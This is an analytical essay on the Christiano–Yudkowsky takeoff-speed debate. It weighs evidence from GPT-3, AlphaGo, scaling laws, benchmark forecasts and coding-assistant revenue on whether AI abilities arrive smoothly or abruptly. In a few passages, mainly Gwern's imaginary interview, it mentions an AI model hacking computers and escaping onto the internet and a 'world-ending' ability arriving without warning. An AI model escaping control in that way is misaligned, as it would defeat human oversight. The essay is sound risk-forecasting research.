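The other attempt to test GPT-3 against a trend came in November 2021, in the comments under the chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky had said that people who found *Takeoff Speeds* convincing were the sort who had been "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano called this condescending and wrong. "To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's," he wrote, using "mainline" to mean the course of events a person considers most likely. He added that it was hard to say who had been caught out unless both of them made predictions in advance.

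Barnett supported him with a chart of the best results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text long used to compare language models. He chose it because it had plenty of good data, and he said that other tasks showed a similar pattern. The GPT-3 paper reports a perplexity of 20.5 on this text, against a previous best of 35.8. That is a fall from about 5.2 bits per word to 4.4, and it is the last dip on Barnett's chart. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity "but not a very shocking one", because he thought ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two.

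Barnett's estimate is the most direct application of the years-ahead idea to GPT-3. It is rough because it relies on a single benchmark and a trend he extended by eye. The trend also reflects budgets that were already growing, so "ordinary progress" here assumes that spending keeps rising. A reader who expected budgets to level off in 2020 would have put GPT-3 further ahead.

Barnett had also suggested that GPT-3 impressed people mainly because OpenAI was good at marketing it. Gwern replied that OpenAI had released the paper without even a tweet, and that perplexity was the wrong thing to chart anyway. Barnett withdrew the word "marketing" and said he had meant that OpenAI saw a chance to put a great deal of compute into language models and get about two years ahead of everyone else. That explanation describes a jump in resources, and it fits the evidence better than marketing does.

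Yudkowsky was not satisfied with Christiano's claim to have been unsurprised, because Christiano had not published a forecast of GPT-3. He instead gave some credit to Dario Amodei, one of the leaders of the GPT work at OpenAI, who he said had clearly predicted the result. Christiano replied that someone who expects few surprises has no bold predictions to publish, and that the fair test was for both men to put probabilities on the same questions. Yudkowsky's complaint applies to both of them, since neither could show a dated forecast of GPT-3's abilities.

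Another participant in the thread thought Barnett had charted the wrong variable. If GPT-3 was the first language model that a company could sell successfully, then revenue had suddenly risen after years at zero, and nobody could have predicted when from the Penn Treebank scores. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, including products that go on to develop gradually, so this kind of jump does not set AI apart. Christiano had a more specific standard for a worrying jump. He would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its annual profit went from nothing to $1 billion, but he would be surprised if somebody spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year. GPT-3's first sales were far below that.

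### An earlier jump, before GPT-3

Some people who saw no jump in GPT-3 thought there had been one before it. nostalgebraist (2021) argues in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the new transformer models were a huge advance over what came before, and that the smallest of them, such as the smallest GPT-2, already showed most of that advance. On this view, increasing the models' size mostly made existing strengths more reliable and easier to use.

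Yudkowsky raised a similar possibility during the chat when he asked Christiano whether the scaling graphs would show an interesting jump if transformers were added. Christiano thought not. He said transformers helped significantly, but the gain was not huge compared with the gains from larger models and other design improvements. He conceded that he had only one good graph in mind and was partly predicting what the others would look like. Nobody in the exchange produced the graphs, so they did not settle whether the move to transformers was a technological jump.

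### AlphaGo

Both camps used AlphaGo to test the distinction between the two kinds of jump. DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, much sooner than many people had expected. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median estimate of the chance that a machine would beat a top player that year was about 30% before DeepMind announced an earlier win over a professional, and about 90% after. The 30% may itself have been partly due to a hint from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had spoken of a breakthrough by the time the question opened.

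Yudkowsky conceded that little in AlphaGo was new, if one counts the standard neural network machinery it used, but he argued that this is why it matters. Many small technical steps led up to AlphaGo, yet its result broke the trend in how well programs play Go. He saw it as a counterexample to the inference that small changes in technology lead to small changes in ability.

Christiano called AlphaGo "very unsurprising". When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky later discussed the size of the jump again, he suggested that Yudkowsky was overestimating it. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of the strength of chess programs over time, and to say whether neural networks that evaluate positions would make a noticeable jump in it. Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked on it intensively for decades. If the same idea barely shows on the chess graph, AlphaGo's lead is better evidence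 of how little effort had gone into Go than of how powerful the idea was.

The objector on the LessWrong post had made the same point more bluntly, citing AlphaGo as a case where the jump came from resources. Gwern's comments give a good reason to doubt that money alone explains the jump. Before AlphaGo, the best programs chose moves by playing out many possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Gwern wrote that progress with this method had stalled, and that in 2021 programs using it alone still came nowhere near human champions. More spending on the old method would not have beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind combined tree search with neural networks, and it also had far more computing power than the small teams previously working on Go.

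GPT-3 is a much clearer example of a jump that came from spending more money, because it differed from the smaller models in its series mainly in size.

Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agree that AlphaGo was possible because few well-resourced teams were attempting anything similar. Yudkowsky wrote that no other medium-sized team with a large company's hardware was trying to build anything like it, even though firms were investing billions in improving other kinds of software. The two disagree about whether the first very powerful AI will also come from a neglected area. Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, so that someone will take any profitable step towards it early. Yudkowsky thinks a trillion dollars could go into AI research while the system that matters is an odd prototype outside the main effort.

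## The argument that smooth curves point to gradual takeoff

By the end of 2020, people who expected a gradual takeoff had evidence that Christiano had lacked in 2018. Researchers could estimate a model's loss before training it, and on most tasks GPT-3 scored about as well as a careful reader would have guessed from the smaller models' results. The argument is that if AI keeps improving this steadily, its effects on the world will grow steadily too, and people will live with fairly powerful AI for years before anyone builds overwhelmingly powerful AI.

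### Four premises

The reasoning needs four premises:

1. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. Scores on downstream tasks rise steadily as loss falls.
3. AI becomes steadily more useful, as measured by what people pay for it and do with it, as its task scores rise.
4. Competing developers spend so heavily that none of them can get far ahead of the others.

The premise about loss has the most support, including from Kaplan's formulas and the GPT-3 series. Even critics accept it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) doubt much of the work that other researchers have based on the scaling laws, but they call the laws for loss "well established".

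Christiano defended the premise about spending in *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half as much and train a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, because that AI would earn enormous profits in the meantime.

In his September 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano based his estimate of takeoff speed on steady improvement in AI. He expected AI to become gradually more useful in any given field until its output matched that of the people working there. He thought the time AI then took to become "twice as impactful" would indicate how fast things would move afterwards, and he put that time at about a year, not weeks.

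If AI systems do 1% as much AI research as people do and their contribution doubles every year, they will match the human researchers in six to seven years. If it doubles every week, they will do so in less than seven weeks. Both curves are smooth, so Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff also requires a long doubling time. He expects one because AI should be improving at about its present rate when it overtakes people, unless research spending is growing much faster by then.

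Christiano also thought the size of a jump depends on when somebody builds the first version of a product. If they build it before the technology is good enough to matter, the first version is weak and later versions improve on it step by step, whereas a first version built late has a large effect immediately. He believed people usually build the first version somewhat early.

### How Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's scores

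Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was an early attempt to predict task scores from loss. He used the scores OpenAI had published for its eight GPT-3 models to estimate how much better larger models would do.

Finnveden plotted the scores against loss rather than model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, so the small ones scored higher than they would have under compute-efficient training. A trend line against size would therefore have started too high and risen too slowly. He wanted to know the best score achievable with a given amount of compute, and loss was a convenient link because Kaplan's formulas relate it to compute. He used the logarithm of the loss, which has a linear relation to the logarithms of size, data and compute.

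This method assumes that two models with the same loss do about equally well on tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is larger and trained on less. Finnveden was willing to assume this, and he hoped that deviations on individual tests would average out.

The next problem was that the tests use different scales. A model that guesses at random gets 25% on a test with four choices and close to 0% on a trivia quiz. Finnveden rescaled every score so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the best possible result:

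$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score from guessing}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score from guessing}}$$

On a four-choice test where the best possible score is 95%, a model that gets 60% has a normalised score of (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or one half. He often estimated the best possible score himself. Where OpenAI reported a human score, he set the best possible score about 5 points above it. For translation, he could not find good data, so he guessed.

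Finnveden then grouped the tests into the 11 categories from OpenAI's paper, such as translation, reading comprehension and trivia questions, and gave each category equal weight. OpenAI's own average shows a sharp acceleration at the largest model. Arithmetic has ten tests, while the average category has about four and a half, so a sudden gain in arithmetic pulls up the whole average. With equal weights, much of the acceleration disappears. Finnveden admitted that equal weights aren't ideal either, since they count a single set of verbal analogies as heavily as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight tests of language understanding.

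Scores in most categories rose in nearly a straight line as the logarithm of the loss fell, and at similar rates. He found this surprising for such different tasks, but noted that one reason is that researchers choose tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for the models of their day.

Three categories did not fit the smooth pattern. On arithmetic and word scrambling, which requires putting shuffled letters back in order, performance did not improve with size among the small models, then rose very fast among the largest. The third was Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), on which even GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. ANLI asks whether a statement is consistent with a short passage. People wrote its questions in three rounds, each time looking for questions that would fool a model trained on the earlier rounds.

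Finnveden thought arithmetic and scrambling were narrow tasks that a model gets right quite reliably once it has found the trick. He acknowledged that further scaling could surprise people if the tasks that transform the world are similarly narrow. But he expected most of the value to come from doing well on a wide range of tasks, so he lowered his estimate of the chance that scaling alone would bring a big surprise. He did not rule out a surprise from a new algorithm.

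### Two ways to extend the line

Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and with sigmoids, S-shaped curves that he assumed would be steepest at a normalised score of one half. He left arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI out of the straight-line forecasts, and only ANLI out of the sigmoid ones. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%, where progress usually slows. He thought the sigmoids were a more sensible middle guess but probably a little pessimistic, because they start to bend soon and the data had shown little bending.

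It is very hard to tell from noisy data where an S-curve will bend unless many of the points lie beyond the bend, and in 2020 almost none did. The forecasts also covered a far wider range of compute than the data did.

He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times were enough, and he thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times would be. That much compute would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but he expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

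He also considered how useful such a model would be, which bears on the premise that usefulness follows scores. He expected it to make automating customer service, routine assistant work and some research assistance quite easy, though companies might take years to adopt it. He did not expect it to automate most of the economy. Cost was another limit. GPT-3 cost 1 cent per 250 tokens in 2020, and if prices rose in proportion to size, a much larger model would eventually cost 1 cent per word. That is about what an employer pays per word for someone on $10 an hour who reads or writes 15 words a minute.

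### PaLM and GPT-4 against the forecast

Finnveden soon checked this forecast against newer models. In April 2022 Google published the scores of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, so its training compute was about eight times GPT-3's. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) adds those scores to the old graph, with the sigmoids still fitted only to the GPT-3 series. In May 2023 Finnveden did the same for GPT-4, using an outside estimate that put its compute at about 60 times GPT-3's. By then he had replaced Kaplan's formulas with Chinchilla's.

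| | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| What Finnveden could compare | Most of the original categories | Four single tests |
| Above the forecast | SuperGLUE | ARC (school science questions) |
| About as forecast | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | HellaSwag (choosing the right ending) |
| Below the forecast | Sentence completion, Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to), trivia questions | WinoGrande (harder pronoun questions), DROP (reading with arithmetic) |
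| Average | On the forecast | On the forecast |

PaLM also did much better on ANLI, a test on which GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. This didn't surprise Finnveden, because performance that follows an S-curve rises quickly after the flat bottom.

Finnveden gave several reasons not to make much of the averages, though they appear to support the premise that scores follow loss. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's size and training text. The category weights were arbitrary. PaLM and GPT-4 also benefited from years of better methods, which should have let them beat a forecast based on 2020 techniques, so only matching it was slightly disappointing.

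Another weakness is that many of these tests were almost solved by then. If the forecast score is 90% and the maximum is 100%, even a much better model can beat the forecast by at most 10 points. The GPT-4 check in particular was therefore unlikely to show that the forecast was wrong.

Chinchilla also complicated the forecast. The curves stayed smooth, but Finnveden explained under the PaLM post that the new training recipe moves a forecast earlier or later depending on its method. Forecasts that extend task scores, as his did, should move earlier, because developers now get a lower loss from the same compute. But Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive had partly based the compute requirement on the number of connections in the human brain. A model of that size now needed much more text than Kaplan's recipe implied. When Finnveden put the new numbers into his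 copy of her calculation, the median compute requirement rose by a factor of roughly 300, which moved the date later.

### Later tests of whether scores follow scale

Finnveden had eight data points from one laboratory. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers 36 model sizes from 11 designs, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI followed the same steps, predicting loss from model size and data, then scores from loss. It tested its forecasts by fitting a curve to the results of the smaller models and checking how far off the curve was for the largest ones.

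Sigmoid forecasts of the average score on two large collections of tests, made one order of magnitude ahead, were off by 6 percentage points on average. The smaller models in the fit had to have made some progress already, because a forecaster who had seen only models that failed at almost everything could not have predicted a steep rise.

Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. Epoch AI could forecast more than half of them with an error under 10%, but its forecasts for a minority were far off. It attributed earlier researchers' finding that task scores were unpredictable to their having looked at only a few models. With more models, scores that seem to jump suddenly may turn out to follow a curve.

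In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, researchers at Stanford and Toronto, analyzed the published scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common tests, without training any models themselves. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to look for a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the differences between models. One quantity, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main quantity rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

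Ruan and colleagues then used these quantities to predict performance on harder tasks. Several abilities that others had called emergent, meaning that they seemed to appear in large models without warning, followed a smooth sigmoid that could be fitted using only fairly weak models. They also used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform multi-step tasks as an agent.

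This is the best evidence that abilities improve together. The gradualist argument needs this to be true if progress in many abilities is to give warning of the rest. But the forecasts predict a model's scores on hard tests from its scores on simple ones, so someone must already have built the model and run the simple tests. Compute also predicts ability much less well across model families than within one. In these data, ten times more compute raised the main quantity by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family and by 0.13 in its older OPT family. A laboratory that finds a better training method can therefore get well ahead of a rival with the same compute, even if progress within each laboratory's own models is smooth.

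Lourie and colleagues found much less regularity when they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study one at a time. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped, wandered, showed no trend, or rose and then fell, and on some tasks the larger models did worse. Lourie and colleagues also compared the trends on ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, and singled out three that clearly differed. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose cleanly in one group's results and went up and down in the other's.

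I think that these findings conflict less than they seem to.

Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight-line relation to a transformed loss, so they classed S-curves as irregular. Epoch AI and Ruan's group allowed S-curves, and Epoch AI's most accurate forecasts were for averages over many tasks, in which the irregular ones partly cancel out. Forecasters can predict fairly reliably whether AI will be better overall after another tenfold increase in compute, but not whether it will be able to do one particular dangerous thing.

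The evidence for Finnveden's assumption that models with equal loss are equally able is mixed. Lourie and colleagues list three studies in which models of different sizes with the same loss tended to score the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models with identical loss differed substantially in how well they performed tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) leaves loss out and proposes a formula that predicts test accuracy directly from training compute.

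How far ahead such forecasts are reliable matters for takeoff. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts of how often a model solves problems when it has to write out its own answers. The forecasts were useful when the largest model used to fit them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable below that. A hundredfold range gives about two years' notice if compute grows tenfold a year, but one developer can cover that range in a single project.

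In the largest study so far, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and looked at the best scores that developers reached with a given amount of compute. They drew a curve under which 98% of the models fell. All the models had gone through post-training, in which developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, for example to follow instructions or solve problems.

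The curve was a sigmoid on all six tests. On four of them, a curve drawn from one period's models also fitted the next period's to within 2 points. On competition mathematics the earlier curve did not fit, because newer models kept getting better scores from the same compute.

The stability on the other four tests is weaker evidence for forecasting than it seems. Most of the periods were only three months long, and Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only at levels of compute that it already covered, so they did not test whether it extends to larger models. Their curve was off by an average of 2.2 points across all six tests, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The mathematics result matters more for the takeoff dispute because it means that scores on a test of reasoning can rise a good deal while pretraining compute, the quantity on the gradualist's graph, stays the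 same.

### Whether a higher score means a more able model

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that a better score indicates greater ability. nostalgebraist questioned that assumption in a long, unfinished draft published in 2021, with a note that its author no longer endorsed every claim in it.

The draft breaks the enthusiasts' case into steps. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, and it may fall all the way to the irreducible floor. A model that reached the floor would have most human abilities, since nobody can predict the next line of an advanced mathematics textbook without understanding the mathematics. Finally, models will get smarter fast enough along the way to matter. nostalgebraist accepted everything except the last step. The trend is important if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more compute, but irrelevant if it takes a hundred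 orders of magnitude more. Most of the abilities people care about may lie in the last tiny fraction of the loss, where no test could measure the difference between two models.

Enthusiasts replied that it had already happened, because GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had measured this properly. Training rewarded GPT-3 for continuing a text plausibly, mistakes included, not for giving right answers. A few-shot score therefore depends both on whether the model can do the task and on whether it can work out from the prompt which task the user wants. Larger models get better at both, but readers tend to credit the whole improvement to the model's ability to do the task.

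OpenAI had found that GPT-3 translated French better after seeing examples, but a few dozen sentences are too few to teach anyone French. A pseudonymous researcher called janus repeated the test and found that, without examples, the model often didn't try to translate and instead printed a blank line or another French sentence. The examples mainly made the request clear to a model that could already translate. When the prompt was clear enough, adding examples didn't improve the translations.

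The other piece of evidence was a comparison with BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, BERT-Large did about as well after some further training on each one as GPT-3 did from its prompt. nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 was much more capable than its scores suggested or the extra size had added very little, and that prompting could not show which. In a slight correction added in November 2021, nostalgebraist noted that a method published that March had already brought out more of the ability of GPT-style models, but knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3.

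If this is right, some of the steady rise on Finnveden's graph comes from models getting steadily better at understanding prompts. That is a problem for anyone who reads the graph as a measure of intelligence. It is a smaller problem for gradualists, who need the scores to track usefulness, because understanding what users ask for makes a system more useful.

nostalgebraist also described an even smoother picture of progress than Finnveden's. The training penalty is heaviest where a model predicts worst, so a growing model spends its new capacity on its weakest areas and becomes passable at everything before it is excellent at anything. Abilities then creep up, from seeming to understand 10% of the time to seeming to understand 11% of the time. Arithmetic was the only exception nostalgebraist knew of, until the November note mentioned early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks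 assembled by many researchers. Its organisers had shown four tasks as examples, and on two of them the scores shot up at around 100 billion parameters.

The draft forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that one could almost imagine GPT-3 doing, but stay weak at abstract reasoning. The forecast about reasoning was wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best open models, with about three times GPT-3's compute, can solve 54% of the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics. On the same problems, models that had only learned to predict text did much worse than post-trained models, though the two were close on a test of knowledge. This partly supports nostalgebraist's complaint that prompting a raw model gives a poor idea of what it can be made to do. It also means that falling loss accounts for only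 part of the improvement in reasoning.

### What people would pay for Codex

The money an AI system earns is a cruder measure of its ability than a test score, but clever prompts can't inflate it for long. It also bears directly on the premise that usefulness rises steadily with scores. One reader of Finnveden's post thought that premise might fail even if scores rose smoothly, because many jobs need a wide mix of skills, so a lot of automation might arrive together once a system was general enough to do whole jobs.

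Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a case where their predictions would differ, and on 14 September 2021 they considered Codex, the code-writing model that OpenAI had just released. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly and was surprisingly capable, when earlier coding assistants had been of little use. Christiano answered that Codex was not useful yet either. He expected coding assistants to improve gradually from a poor start, and to speed up programming a great deal before the most powerful systems arrived.

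Christiano also tentatively predicted that income from Codex would rise quickly to some starting level under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might be persuaded to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano replied that this was not a fair bet for him, since a large jump in value would surprise him but a product that failed to make money would not surprise him much. Yudkowsky said that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and most programmers adopted it. They discussed scoring a bet by whether the income curve looked smooth or jumpy, but could not say how to measure that, and made no bet.

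If income had started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year, it would have reached $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. The real market grew much faster. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive said GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant originally built on Codex, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. In November 2025 the company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, said its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, reached the same level that month, six months after its general release, and had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026.

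None of these figures is audited. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so a growing company will not yet have earned that much in any year. Anthropic and Cursor's maker were private companies and did not publish audited accounts when they made these statements. Microsoft does, but its accounts do not list Copilot's revenue separately. The figures also overlap, because Cursor pays Anthropic and other developers for the models it uses.

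Even with generous allowance for all this, Christiano's number was much too low. Growth from $10 million to $1 billion in four years means more than tripling every year, and that counts only one product. Under the literal terms of the bet, Yudkowsky would have won, but he would also have won if Codex had earned nothing, so the win would be little evidence for his view of how AI develops.

The shape of the growth is harder to judge. Claude Code's revenue went from nothing to $1 billion in about half a year, which is a jump for that product alone. But programmers had been paying for weaker assistants since 2022, and those earlier products had already grown large. That fits Christiano's picture, in which others improve on weak first versions, but it happened several times faster than he expected. He had warned in the chat that the size of each step would depend on arbitrary decisions about release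 timing, and Yudkowsky had warned that competition could keep a company's earnings well below its product's value to customers. For both reasons, revenue is an imperfect measure of how fast the underlying models improved.

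## The argument that a smooth loss curve hides jumps in ability

Gwern and Yudkowsky accepted that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but denied that this helps anyone foresee what AI will be able to do. If important abilities arrive abruptly while loss falls smoothly, takeoff could be sudden even if every trend on the gradualists' graphs continued.

### Gwern's comment of November 2021

Gwern made this case in a reply to Barnett's chart of Penn Treebank results. He had already complained, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens. In the reply, he wrote that GPT-3 was important because it showed that scaling kept working after most researchers had dismissed it, and because it could do things nobody had forecast.

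"Progress is made out of stacked sigmoids," he wrote, meaning that each ability follows its own S-curve. He believed that hundreds or thousands of these curves, starting at different scales, average out to the smooth fall in loss.

A single ability can improve abruptly without a visible jump in the total loss. The fitted loss curve falls by 0.06 nats between the GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Suppose mastering some skill lowers the loss by 0.001 nats, because few passages of text require it. Even if the larger model had the skill completely and the smaller one lacked it, the skill would account for only a sixtieth of the fall.

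Gwern next argued that nobody could say which abilities a model would have at a given loss. As he put it, a model scoring 0.95 bits per character on Penn Treebank was a laughable toy, one scoring 0.90 was largely useless and one scoring 0.80 was useful, and one cannot explain the difference from the scores alone. OpenAI's researchers may have had faith in scaling, but in 2015 they could not have predicted that interesting behaviour would begin at about a billion parameters and become impressive at about a hundred billion.

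Gwern illustrated this with an imaginary interview in which a forecaster is asked at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which abilities will appear next, and how much money another 0.01 bits would bring in. The forecaster cannot answer any of these questions and keeps offering to extend the line. Gwern allowed one exception, that a model with a low enough perplexity must have human-level ability. But that information comes too late, and he compared relying on it to Russian roulette, where the player learns that a chamber was empty by pulling the trigger.

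One commenter saw a problem with the stacked S-curves. If a new method's curve is independent of the old one's, someone should sometimes discover a better method early and push the record far above its trend. Such leaps are rare, which suggests gradual progress. The commenter then suggested an answer, that a better method may need more compute before it works at all. An early AlphaGo on weak hardware would have lost to the older Go programs, so nobody would have noticed a jump.

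Another commenter defended the straight lines by comparing them to Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper and denser transistors. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone's release date from that trend, but anyone who trusted it knew that more changes that large were coming. In the same way, the falling loss was a reason to expect the next model to surprise people about as much as the last one had. This forecast has held up well, but it is little comfort to a gradualist because it doesn't specify what the surprises will be.

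### The "shell game"

Yudkowsky wrote that Gwern's questions were part of the reason he had trouble betting with Christiano. He saw them as possible breaks from trend that he might hear about one day, and he cared about a smooth graph of perplexity only where it had a known relation to them. He asked whether gradualism was "sort of a shell game", in which gradualists point to a smooth trend in loss when asked for evidence, then expect smoothness in what AI does in the world, where the known results are jumpy.

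He expected that even if AI destroyed the world, somebody could look back and find smooth trends underneath. Observers who had watched AI develop on several other planets could use those trends, because they would know where on the curves the abrupt changes fall. The roboticist Hans Moravec correctly forecast that by about 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations per second, a plausible estimate of the human brain's computing power. The forecast did not help anyone predict when AGI would arrive, because nobody knew what AI could do with that much computation.

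Christiano called Gwern's interview a straw man because forecasters usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, as Finnveden did, not perplexity alone. The shell game charge is fair against anyone who argues directly from loss to effects on the world. To rebut Finnveden, Yudkowsky would need to argue that the tested tasks are a poor guide to untested ones such as hacking, deception or AI research, and neither side had good evidence about that in 2021.

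### Scaling compute a hundredfold at a time

A commenter who defended Gwern explained how a smooth curve can look like a jump. Suppose that a model's success rate on some task rises from 10% to 90% as compute grows tenfold. With the usual formula for an S-curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4.39x}}$$

where $x$ is the distance from the midpoint, counted in factors of ten of compute. The rate is 10% at $x=-0.5$ and 90% at $x=0.5$.

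A laboratory that triples its compute with every model will usually train two models on the steep part and see the ability coming. A laboratory that increases its compute a hundredfold moves two units of $x$ at a time. If one model is at $x=-1$ and the next at $x=1$, their success rates are 1.2% and 98.8%. The steep part is one unit wide, so a model will land on it by chance half the time. Even then the warning may be poor. If that model is at the midpoint, the first sign of the ability is a 50% success rate, up from 0.015% for the model before it.

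The commenter thought this had happened with GPT-3's arithmetic, and feared that it could also happen with a "world-ending" ability, with no detectable warning.

Laboratories can reduce this danger by training smaller versions first, as OpenAI did. If each version uses a third of the compute of the next, all the smaller versions together use only about half as much as the largest. But testing them gives warning only of abilities that somebody thinks to test, and outsiders see only the models the company releases.

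### Tasks that need many correct steps

In a reply to nostalgebraist, janus described another way steady improvement can produce a sudden gain. Many tasks require a long series of steps, and one serious mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the mistakes are independent, it completes all $n$ steps correctly with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
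|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A rise in single-step accuracy from 95% to 99% looks minor on a graph, but on a 50-step task it turns a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds more often than not. janus used the example of 100 tokens and added that the practical difference is larger than the table suggests, because users can work around rare mistakes but not constant ones. In experiments by janus and collaborators, larger models were far better at solving mathematics problems in several steps, while accuracy on the same problems in one step rose more evenly with model size.

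nostalgebraist had not thought of this argument before and took it seriously, but pointed out that writing ordinary text is also a process of many steps, and its quality improves smoothly with size. One reason is that a badly chosen word makes a text odd without ruining it, and oddness comes in degrees. Another is that ordinary writing is easy, so even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. The argument therefore applies only while the accuracy per step passes through the range where the product changes quickly. Every task with many steps must pass through that range at some scale, though, and nostalgebraist wondered whether researchers could make any ability appear suddenly by forcing models to exercise it in many steps. The same reasoning might explain arithmetic, if a model works through a sum in stages as the numbers pass through its layers.

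The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the model fail the task. A model that corrected half of its mistakes would raise its per-step accuracy from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of completing the 50-step task from 8% to 28%. GPT-3 couldn't delete a word once it had written it, so janus's assumption fit the models of 2021 better than it fits later ones.

### Go ratings and the human line

Someone else in the thread described what a gradualist would need in order to turn a smooth curve into a forecast of sudden events. Go players have Elo ratings, numbers that determine the expected result of a game. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent wins with probability

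$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Suppose a program's rating climbs steadily by 100 points a year. When it is 200 points below the human champion, it wins 24% of games and about 9% of five-game matches. Four years later it is 200 points above, and it wins 76% of games and 91% of matches. The program would seem to go from losing to winning almost overnight to anyone who only read about the matches, but a person with the rating chart could have predicted years earlier when it would overtake the champion, provided the chart showed both ratings on the same scale.

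Nobody could draw such a line on a graph of loss. Gwern accepted Elo as a sensible measure for Go, because a higher rating is the goal itself, and said he would adopt a smooth baseline for AI risk if a similar rating existed for the ability to take over the world.

The commenter who proposed the Go chart gave computer security as an example of a line still missing. Sometime between 2020 and 2050, AI would probably become able to find serious weaknesses in the software of 2020. In hindsight the change would seem sudden, even if the models had been improving steadily on toy problems. The commenter thought Christiano's side would mostly agree, but would find it odd to consider the AI alone when defenders would also have better tools.

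### Christiano, Barnett and the difficulty of betting

Christiano wanted a test that could prove him wrong. He was willing to forecast the jobs AI would do, the money people would pay for it, and its score on any existing benchmark, and he asked Yudkowsky to suggest other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. "If you can't propose anything, I'm skeptical," Christiano wrote. He also thought that the spikes on Gwern's list were mostly artefacts of measurement, a claim that researchers later tested.

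Barnett found it "a bit suspicious" that the smooth quantity was always easy to measure and the jumpy one always hard. He did not expect many tasks on which performance jumps while perplexity falls smoothly, though he allowed that arithmetic might be one. His counterexample was Google's January 2020 paper on its chatbot Meena. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the average of the two marks rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. This is good evidence that a quality people care about can track loss, but it is close to the most favourable case possible, because a chatbot's job is to continue a conversation and its loss measures how well it predicts conversations.

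Barnett also argued that nobody in Christiano's camp had called GPT-3's abilities impossible, and that Gwern himself had said GPT-3 showed the trends continuing, which is what people who extrapolate trends expect. Gwern asked him to name anyone who in 2018 had forecast few-shot learning at ten times GPT-2's size. Barnett could not, but he considered this a much more specific demand than asking for a forecast of a model with GPT-3's measured scores.

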